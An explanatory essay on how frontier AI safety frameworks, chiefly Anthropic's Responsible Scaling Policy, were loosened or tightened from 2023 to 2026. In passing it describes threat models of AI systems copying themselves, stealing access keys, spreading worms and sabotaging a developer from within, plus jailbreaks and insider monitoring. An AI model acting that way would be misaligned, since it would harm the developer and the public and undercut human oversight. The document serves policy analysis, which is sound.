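# How AI safety commitments are revised when capability forecasts change

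## What do AI safety commitments promise, and what do they assume about the future?

AI safety commitments are promises by AI developers, and sometimes by governments, to take specified precautions when AI systems reach specified levels of ability. Most of the companies' promises appear in a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer explains how it will measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as being on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Safety frameworks most often address biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself.

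METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first one that September, including a promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed a common set of voluntary promises, and four more joined later. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the AGORA archive reproduces, each signatory promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless something reduces it. If nothing could keep the risk below the threshold, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. They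 also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares twelve frameworks. Nine of the developers defined dangerous levels of capability, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve said they would or might update their policies.

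### One threshold, from test to release

Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs time to add them. X is the capability threshold, and Y is a set of safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering and monitoring what users ask, and guarding the model's weights, which are the numerical parameters that make up the model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's protections.

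One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, for example, is met if a model could significantly help a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

Staff first run a quick check of whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one they tested in full. It qualifies if its performance has improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in training computation, or if six months of better techniques for getting results out of models have accumulated. A model that meets either condition gets the full assessment. Staff map the likely routes to a weapon, test the skills each route needs, and run the tests on versions without safety training so that refusals do not hide ability. They also informally forecast how much the results will improve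 before the next round. If the company cannot show that the model is well short of the threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it.

Crossing the capability threshold triggers a stricter set of safeguards, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Staff must show that realistic attackers are very unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from a model in use. They must also show that stored weights are strongly protected against criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but this protection need not cover a state that targets Anthropic in particular.

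The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the safeguards suffice. Before going ahead, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on the policy. If the safeguards are not ready, the two may approve stopgaps that give the same level of assurance. Without such stopgaps, the company must withdraw the model or, if the gap is in security, delete its weights. It must also pause training equally capable models until it meets the security standard.

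Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company did so because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them, and that it might remove them if later tests put the model below the threshold.

OpenAI's procedure has the same structure, with two capability levels called High and Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a delegate, makes the final decision and may act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it.

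### Four forecasts inside the promise

If-then commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about the future can all accept them. Those who expect dangerous models soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who expect them late or never have agreed to little more than running some tests. This was one of the Carnegie Endowment essay's main arguments, and it holds for disagreements about timing. But someone still has to choose which capability triggers the commitment, prepare the safeguards and find a way to tell when a model has that capability, and each of these tasks requires assumptions about the future.

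A hypothetical developer makes a single commitment to install misuse filters and secure a model's weights before release if the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. This commitment can go wrong in four ways.

A commitment to test for particular dangerous abilities depends on the developer's guess about which ones will appear. If the tests cover only biology, a model that is mediocre at biology but superb at breaking into computer networks will pass them all, and the developer can release it with no extra protection and still keep its word. A developer can also require safeguards for an ability that turns out not to need them. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3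 safeguards, and reduced the trigger to a checkpoint for further testing. Some safeguards, especially good security for model weights, partly protect against bad guesses because they help against many threats, including ones nobody has thought of, a point also made in the Carnegie Endowment essay.

Commitments also rest on assumptions about how fast capabilities will advance. Suppose our developer expects a model to reach the threshold in three years and hires a safeguards team on that schedule, but a model gets there in one. The developer must then hold back a finished product for two years, release it and break the promise, or rewrite the promise. The threshold itself can also depend on a guess about speed. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined its upper threshold for automated AI research as two years of normal progress in one year. To define normal progress, staff multiplied three estimates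 of yearly growth: 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms, and 3 for improvements made after training. This gives about 35 times a year, so they squared 35 and rounded the result to 1,000 to set the threshold. They described the last factor as an informal estimate, and an error in it would put the threshold in the wrong place.

Even if a commitment correctly predicts a danger and when it will arrive, the tests and safeguards may not be ready. Quick tests may be too easy to settle whether a novice could really succeed, while a proper laboratory trial takes a year. Or the tests may clearly show the danger, but the filters may still let harmful material through. Anthropic (2026) described having the first problem. Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not make a strong case that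 the risk was high. A long laboratory study was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. On safeguards, the company cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

If a developer does all it promised but a rival releases an equally capable model with no filters, a would-be attacker can use the rival's model. The first developer has spent money on safeguards and lost customers, and the world is not much safer. The people who drafted these policies foresaw this, and many included a competitor clause, which lets a developer change its safeguards in response to what its rivals do. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed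 a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI set tighter conditions: it must confirm rigorously that a rival has released such a system, admit the change publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Both clauses rest on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what other models already pose.

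This last forecast also covers governments. In Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, governments would be helping with safeguards too difficult for one company. In February 2026, the company wrote that government action had been slow and that advancing capabilities were not enough to bring it about.

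Developers will probably notice some of these errors faster than others, and be more willing to revise their commitments because of them. A commitment becomes harder to keep when a threshold arrives early, a test is inconclusive, or a rival has no safeguards. But when a developer has overlooked a dangerous ability, nothing happens inside the company, because no test fails and no launch is delayed.

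### Revision, breach and their neighbours

When a developer revises a commitment, it adopts new wording that governs what it does from then on. Under the 2025 RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new version, with a log of differences, before it takes effect.

A developer breaches a commitment when it violates the text without changing it. Our invented developer would do this by releasing the weapon-capable model without the filters. A reinterpretation also leaves the text unchanged, but the people applying it give the words a new meaning. If "novice" comes to mean someone with no scientific training at all, a model that helps biology undergraduates no longer counts. Anthropic authorized its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to resolve unintentionally ambiguous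 wording, and aimed to clarify it at the next update.

A commitment lapses when it stops having effect without anyone deciding to end it. It may have reached its end date, or the developer may have promised to send its test results to a government office that has since closed. Neglecting a commitment that still applies is a breach. An exception waives a commitment for one model and keeps it for the rest. The stopgaps in Anthropic's policy are similar, but they must give the same assurance as the safeguards they replace.

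People argue about whether a commitment has been revised or broken. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 with no public definition of ASL-4. The post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* treats this as a broken promise, but also reports the company's reply that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's own changelog gives a later date. Its entry for March 31, 2025 records a decision to stop promising to define the next level's tests in advance. Both dates fall before the release, so this was a revision, though not necessarily a good one. A developer that rewrites a rule the day before it would have broken it also commits no breach, so it matters how a revision changes the commitment.

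### Six dimensions of direction

A revision loosens a commitment if it requires less of the developer and tightens it if it requires more. One revision can do both, so its direction has to be judged separately on each of six dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the threshold | How capable a model must be before safeguards fall due | The developer waits for a more capable model before acting |
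| Strength of safeguards | How much protection the developer owes, and against whom | It drops state-backed hackers from the attackers it must stop |
| Range | Which models and activities the policy covers | It exempts models that only its own staff use |
| Standard of evidence | How strong the proof must be, and who has to supply it | It may release unless tests prove danger, where it once had to show safety |
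| Discretion | How much the wording leaves to the developer's judgement | It replaces "every six months" with "regularly" |
| Openness | What outsiders can see and check | It stops publishing test results |

Raising a threshold loosens a commitment. A single edit can also tighten a commitment in one respect and loosen it in another. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far from the threshold. This arguably raised the standard of evidence, since passing a fixed list of tests was no longer enough. It also let staff choose the tests, which gave them more discretion.

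Openness here covers only information that reaches people outside the company. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reduced the group of employees guaranteed to see unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It also required the company to tell the public whenever it withholds part of a report. Only the second change affects openness, and it tightens the commitment.

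An invented revision shows how the dimensions work together. A developer's framework covers every model it trains. It requires filters once a model can help a biology graduate with any one difficult step in making a known pathogen, and it lets the company keep outside reviews of its tests private. The new version requires filters only when a model can help with the whole process, and it no longer covers models that only staff use. It also requires an outside laboratory to publish its review of the tests before each public release. The higher threshold and narrower range make the commitment looser on two dimensions, while it is tighter on openness and unchanged on the other three. There is no obvious way to weigh these changes against each other, and counting them would miss how they interact, because the laboratory will never review the in-house models that the same revision exempted.

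## How did Anthropic amend its policy as models neared its first thresholds?

Anthropic revised version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy three times before releasing a model under ASL-3 safeguards. It rewrote the policy as version 2.0 in October 2024, then changed a few passages in each of versions 2.1 and 2.2, in March and May 2025. It rewrote the policy again in February 2026.

In 2023 Anthropic expected that its ASL-3 requirements might start to constrain it within a year or two. They took effect twenty months later, with Claude Opus 4, so the company forecast the timing well. Its stated reasons for the revisions mostly concern what its staff could measure and which threats its safeguards had to stop.

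### The numbers in version 1.0

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to reach the same performance without better training techniques.

The company also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, which meant that tests should give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model was just short of the warning point in one round of tests, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next round and still be at most two-thirds of the dangerous level. This left staff some room to finish testing. If a model set off the warning and the next level's security was not ready, training had to stop.

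Anthropic listed five sample tasks to test for early signs of autonomous replication, the self-copying ability that then triggered ASL-3. Each task would take an expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a simple worm that would spread through poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them.

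### The rewrite of October 2024

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes version 2.0 to a year of experience with the first policy and to risk management practices from other high-consequence industries. Version 2.0 removed most of the numbers that were in the first policy.

Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with a checkpoint that a model reached when it could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour tasks. The company aimed to have ASL-3 security finished or nearly finished by then. It explained that it had chosen the original threshold to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that the old threshold's pass mark of half the tasks is difficult to translate into a level of risk to society. But the threshold that Anthropic added in the same version of the policy,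 for automated AI research, requires a more capable model, so safeguards could be required later than before.

Anthropic also doubled the testing interval to six months, because it had found that the three-month deadline led teams to run tests often instead of making them more thorough. This explanation is plausible, and a hurried test that misses an ability is worse than a later one that finds it. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger, but it could now rely on a result for twice as long while people found better ways to get dangerous work out of the same model.

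Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it judged the science of testing too immature to determine how large the gap between a model and a threshold should be. Staff would rely on informal forecasts instead. Such a forecast may well be more honest than a number nobody can verify, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to make one.

Under version 1.0, staff who found a test too cautious had to write a new one and amend the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming training. Anthropic later stopped specifying tests in advance because, it said, fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

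Anthropic treated safeguards in a similar way. In 2023 it had expected world-class experts to spend at least many dozens of hours per subject trying to get dangerous help from an ASL-3 model, and had promised to keep usage records for at least 30 days. Version 2.0 instead required that realistic attackers be highly unlikely to get such help consistently. It didn't specify the hours of testing or the pass mark, so that the company could adapt its safeguards as it learned more about the risks. This also prevents a developer from satisfying the rule with many hours of useless testing. However, the new standard is harder to audit than a promise to keep records for 30 days, because "highly unlikely" is a judgement made by Anthropic's own executives. The company also limited the intensive attack testing to generally available systems, and would rely on access controls and monitoring for its own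 staff and trusted users.

Some changes were larger than the changelog suggests. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised that under ASL-3 security even states could not steal the weights without significant expense. In version 2.0, it excluded states that specifically target the company, and it wrote in the changelog that it had "clarified" which attackers ASL-3 security had to stop.

The changelog also leaves out the new competitor clause. In 2023 Anthropic had written that dangerous models from other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It had expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development, and only in consultation with governments. The new clause could apply to any other developer and did not require Anthropic to consult governments first. Nor does the changelog mention that Anthropic dropped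 a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, although it kept the promise to pause.

On the six dimensions, most of the changes loosened the policy:

| Change in version 2.0 | Looser on | Tighter on |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | Height of the threshold | None |
| Tests at least every six months instead of three | Standard of evidence | None |
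| Informal estimates replace the sixfold buffer | Height of the threshold, discretion | None |
| Staff argue that a model is far from the threshold, instead of running fixed tests | Discretion | Standard of evidence |
| Required results replace listed safeguards | Discretion | None |
| Intensive attack testing covers only generally available systems | Range | None |
| ASL-3 security no longer covers states that target Anthropic | Strength of safeguards | None |
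| New competitor clause | Discretion | None |
| Yearly outside review of procedures; notice to the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 | None | Standard of evidence, openness |

### Did the rules change to fit past conduct?

With version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0, and admitted four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
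- Staff had replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although one reading of an ambiguous passage required an amendment.
- Some tests left out basic methods for getting the best results from a model, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers.
- In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

The company judged that all four had posed minimal risk.

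In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule so that the same conduct would comply in future. It lengthened the interval, let staff change tests without amending the policy, and removed the buffer. In the fourth case, the missing methods, it mainly changed its own practice by keeping track of such gaps. It concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better.

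This looks bad, but the two cases differ. The buffer rule required a prediction that staff did not know how to make, so keeping it would have led to made-up figures or repeated breaches. But Anthropic could have replaced it with a cruder and more cautious margin. The rule on changing tests was ambiguous, and the company had said from the start that the tasks would change.

The delay is the weakest justification for the longer interval. Finishing three days late might justify a few days' grace, but Anthropic added three months. It said the delay had let staff improve their methods, so this argument rests on the company's own judgment that its tests improved. However, outsiders would probably never have learned about the delay if Anthropic had not reported it. Developers will have less reason to make such admissions if people treat every one as proof of bad faith.

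### The promise to define the next level

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 and the tests for its early warning signs before first training a model that needed ASL-3. That way, rules would always exist for the next model without anyone having to write them for every later one. Version 2.0 weakened this promise. Anthropic would add the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and check any model that needed ASL-3 against them before deploying it.

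Anthropic said it dropped the original promise in version 2.1 because capabilities do not naturally come in levels. A model might be far ahead in AI research but mediocre in biology, for example, which makes it unclear what "the next level" means. The company instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The same revision added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately funded state weapons programme, and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Anthropic expected the new weapons threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, but left the details of those safeguards to a later update.

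These additions complicate the accusation that Anthropic broke its word when it released Claude Opus 4. After *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared, the company replied, correctly, that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The post's author answered, also correctly, that Anthropic had promised warning-sign tests as well in 2023, and that the policy still did not include them.

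Anthropic mainly gave up lead time. Under the original promise, the company had to write the next rules before it trained a model that needed ASL-3, when it was hard to know which product those rules would delay. Under version 2.1, it reviews its thresholds while upgrading the safeguards for a particular model, possibly with a launch approaching. It did add a minimum requirement to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it.

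Version 2.1 therefore gave Anthropic more discretion and made the policy less open, since outsiders would see the next set of tests later, if at all. It slightly tightened the safeguard requirements by naming a weapons capability for which ASL-3 would not be enough. On its updates page, Anthropic called the revision minor and described the new promise but not the one it replaced, which readers had to find in the changelog.

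### Insiders and the first use of ASL-3

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it concluded that the model did not need ASL-3 but that a model in the near future might, so it began to prepare. On May 22, 2025, it put ASL-3 into effect for Claude Opus 4, reporting that the model had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tests for weapons work. Anthropic was acting as a precaution, and the stricter standard of evidence in version 2.0 mattered because a developer that had to act only on proof of danger could have released Opus 4 under the old safeguards. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

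On May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.1 of the policy required Anthropic to guard against most theft by insiders, excluding only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders. Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The definition depends on access, not skill, so a junior engineer who can request an hour on such a system counts as sophisticated. ASL-3 still requires protection against theft by employees without such access, who would find it hardest to steal the weights.

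Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger that called for ASL-3 security. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought theft was less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's protections on almost any request. It also thought few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, it worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft.

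The argument about weapons may be right about which route is likelier, but it understates the harm one theft could do. If an employee posted the weights online, anyone could get an unguarded copy. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, but it could not take back those copies. The argument that theft hardly matters for AI research leaves it unclear why the policy still required ASL-3 security for models that can do such research.

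In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard at the last minute to meet it. Greenblatt thought the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its employees may also fail to stop the criminal groups that ASL-3 still covers. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance before the change, but acknowledged that temporary measures, too burdensome to sustain, might have met the old standard.

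The dates fit this suspicion, but they would also fit if Anthropic first read its security standard closely because it was about to apply it. In the changelog, Anthropic cited no test result or incident from the six weeks since version 2.1, and didn't say how many employees were affected or when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The revision clearly loosened the policy on the strength of safeguards and left the other five dimensions mostly unchanged. Whether it also kept Anthropic from breaching its policy depends on what security the company had in place before May 14. The yearly outside review Anthropic had promised might not settle this, because it covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not how well its safeguards worked.

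## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Nine months after Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect, it gave up its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced the promise with plans, public goals and regular risk assessments. Anthropic mainly argued that a developer that pauses alone may let less careful developers take the lead.

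### The old wording and the new

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the line in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in April 2026 to show how firm it had sounded. Anthropic later summarized the policy as a promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

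GovAI points out that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer includes the promise to pause. In the introduction, Anthropic instead lists recommendations for the whole industry and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay models in two situations that depend on its competitors. It is unclear whether it would also pause if it failed to deliver the protections it still promises unilaterally.

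| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic restricts the model and pauses training | Anthropic explains why the benefits justify the risk | Looser on strength of safeguards, discretion |
| Security against theft by states | Required at upper thresholds | Recommended to the industry | Looser on strength of safeguards |
| Automated AI research | First threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | Single threshold at two years of progress in one | Looser on height of the threshold |
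| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered | Looser on range |
| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access | No separate category | Covered | Tighter on range |
| Overall risk | No regular public assessment | Public report every three to six months | Tighter on openness |

Anthropic loosened its commitments for more capable models, where the old promise would have been most burdensome. It did not weaken any protection already in use.

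### Plans, goals and reports

Anthropic now keeps two lists of safeguards. One lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the other lists what every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. The lists nearly match for weapons that someone with an undergraduate science degree could make, because Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better and expects to meet the industry-wide standard in the second list.

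For more capable models, Anthropic promises less than it recommends for the industry as a whole. If a model could help an expert team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19, Anthropic promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and to brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to such a weapon. It recommends that the industry also show that well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat the model's protections or steal its weights. That probably means Security Level 4 on RAND's scale, a level meant to stop theft by states.

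At the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic recommends controls on every insider, including the chief executive, and a strong argument that the models have not developed dangerous goals in training. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models' tendencies, and publish what it finds. In a follow-up post subtitled *Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz objects that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep people safe, a company that makes them and does less is admitting that it isn't doing enough. Anthropic comes close to conceding this when it writes that it alone cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

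Many of the company's plans come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. One is to develop attack testing that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for reporting them. The company says that it will grade its progress in public but that the goals are not hard commitments, so missing one need not delay a model. It may change the goals, but it will try not to lower one simply because the goal is out of reach. This rule is sensible, but Anthropic would have had trouble defending version 3.0 under it, since the company moved security against states to the industry list partly because it thought it could not achieve that security alone.

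Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, staff describe the risk that remains after safeguards and say whether the benefits justify going ahead. The reports cover all public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. They always cover models that do large-scale research with full autonomy. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly without causing alarm because no threshold stops the work.

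Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. For now, "highly capable" means that the model has reached the automated R&D threshold. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether that much has been removed. Reviewers see an almost complete report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish criticism.

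In February 2026 no Anthropic model required a review, although the company had begun trial reviews. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) admits that the bar for requiring a review should ideally be lower, and that it is high partly because the company chose to spend its time elsewhere. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0. Anthropic changed some of its thresholds later in 2026.

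### The collective action argument

Anthropic's case against pausing alone has five steps:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all leading developers do, not just one.
2. The old policy required Anthropic to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level even if nobody else did the same.
3. If it paused to do this while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.
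4. Anthropic would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
5. The world could then be less safe than if Anthropic had kept going, so the company should not bind itself to pause whatever others do.

Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. This means it dropped the promise because of a prediction about its rivals.

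The third and fourth steps depend on how everyone else would react to a pause, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose other developers' models carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and one more developer's model would raise it to 11%. If that developer pauses, its model adds no risk, but the others' risk rises to 12% without its safety research, so pausing makes things worse. Now suppose the pause might also alarm governments into acting, which would cut the risk to 4%. Pausing is then the better choice if the chance of that happening is more than one in eight.

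Karnofsky evidently thinks the real chance is low. In today's politics, he argues, a company that paused alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks governments and rivals are more likely to listen to a proposal to slow down if it comes from a company that could win the race. In GovAI's assessment, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say they think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted collective action. They doubt that a Risk Report that called the risk unacceptable but defended the release anyway would get the same reaction. Both views are guesses about politics, and neither side has a precedent to support its view.

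Anthropic also wrote rules for arguments about marginal risk. If it judges that the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how much the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily approve the report, but if the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve it.

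These rules make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they don't fix its main weakness. If four equally capable developers each ask what would change if they alone stopped, each can truthfully answer "very little", and all four carry on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reasoned this way when he defended staying in the race in a scenario where others are moving ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". Mowshowitz, who quotes him, fears that developers will use the competition as an excuse for almost any release.

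### Which forecasts had failed?

In 2023 Anthropic hoped to start what it calls a race to the top, in which rivals would copy its safeguards and compete to improve on them. This partly worked, since others adopted their own frameworks and some installed filters against biological weapons. But Karnofsky believes some developers close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He may well be right, though this forecast is new and more pessimistic, and he doesn't name any companies.

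The forecast about regulation failed more clearly. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success. Karnofsky, however, sees nothing close to a law that would require specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He recalls that Anthropic wrote its first policy when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak. Anyone who projected the progress of 2023 forward, he says, would have expected a very different 2026.

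Anthropic also expected too much from its tests. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the results of its biology tests stayed ambiguous, and Karnofsky concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine that models would cross a single threshold early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to convince the rest of the world.

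In its announcement, Anthropic notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023 and can now use computers and carry out long tasks. It presents this progress as the kind of change it wrote the policy to handle, rather than as a surprise.

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. Anthropic had not been far wrong about the promise's timing, but it had overestimated how much help it would get in keeping it.

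The dates support this reading. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, three months before Anthropic first used ASL-3. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says staff could read early discussion of something similar that January. So some staff were already discussing a policy without the promise to pause while the company was issuing versions 2.1 and 2.2, which still contained it. Anyone relying on the promise that year would have wanted to know this, even though companies discuss many changes they never make and the board approved this one only shortly before publication.

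Karnofsky describes the revision mainly as a correction of design flaws. He says that neither high risk from current models nor any recent realisation about politics prompted it. He argues that the best goals are ambitious but achievable. The requirement to resist jailbreaks got many departments to cooperate on a hard task they might otherwise have neglected, but the requirements for later levels were so far out of reach that they distorted the company's planning and risk assessment.

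### Three commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A contains what is left of the promise to pause. The first commitment applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay development and release until it can. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

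The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make such an argument for its own. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, again with delays if necessary. The third requires Anthropic to try hard to match any single competitor that adopts a significantly better safeguard, if Anthropic can do so at similar or lower cost. It also covers less capable models, but it doesn't require any delays.

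If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it may have to wait, and if all its close rivals are careful, it must be careful too. Neither of these first two commitments applies if three companies are level and one of them is reckless, so Anthropic would not have to delay. This is the case that the collective action argument describes, and the gap is deliberate. But one reckless company is enough to create this situation, however careful the others are.

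The new policy also allows Anthropic to go ahead with weaker safeguards when it does not know what its competitors are doing, which the old one did not. GovAI explains that the old competitor clause started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if a rival's conduct justified it. The company now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic would need strong evidence about models that its competitors have not released, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

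Karnofsky sees the appendix as a way to signal intentions, with small benefits and small drawbacks. He worries that a stricter version could force Anthropic into an expensive pause that nobody thought was a good idea. The appendix was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic did not breach its policy by replacing it. The company had always reserved the right to amend it, its board approved the change, and it published the new text. Karnofsky makes this point but concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

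Critics complain that people acted on that impression. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. According to the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the company and its staff used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to regulation.

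On LessWrong, the commenter aysja objected that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the policy's central promise. Some had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Thomas was more apologetic, writing that much of the 2023 text and many statements by employees had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism.

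Based on the written record, the critics have a good case, at least about the first version, in which Anthropic expected to loosen its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic then made the promise conditional in two steps. The first was the competitor clause of October 2024, which the changelog omitted.

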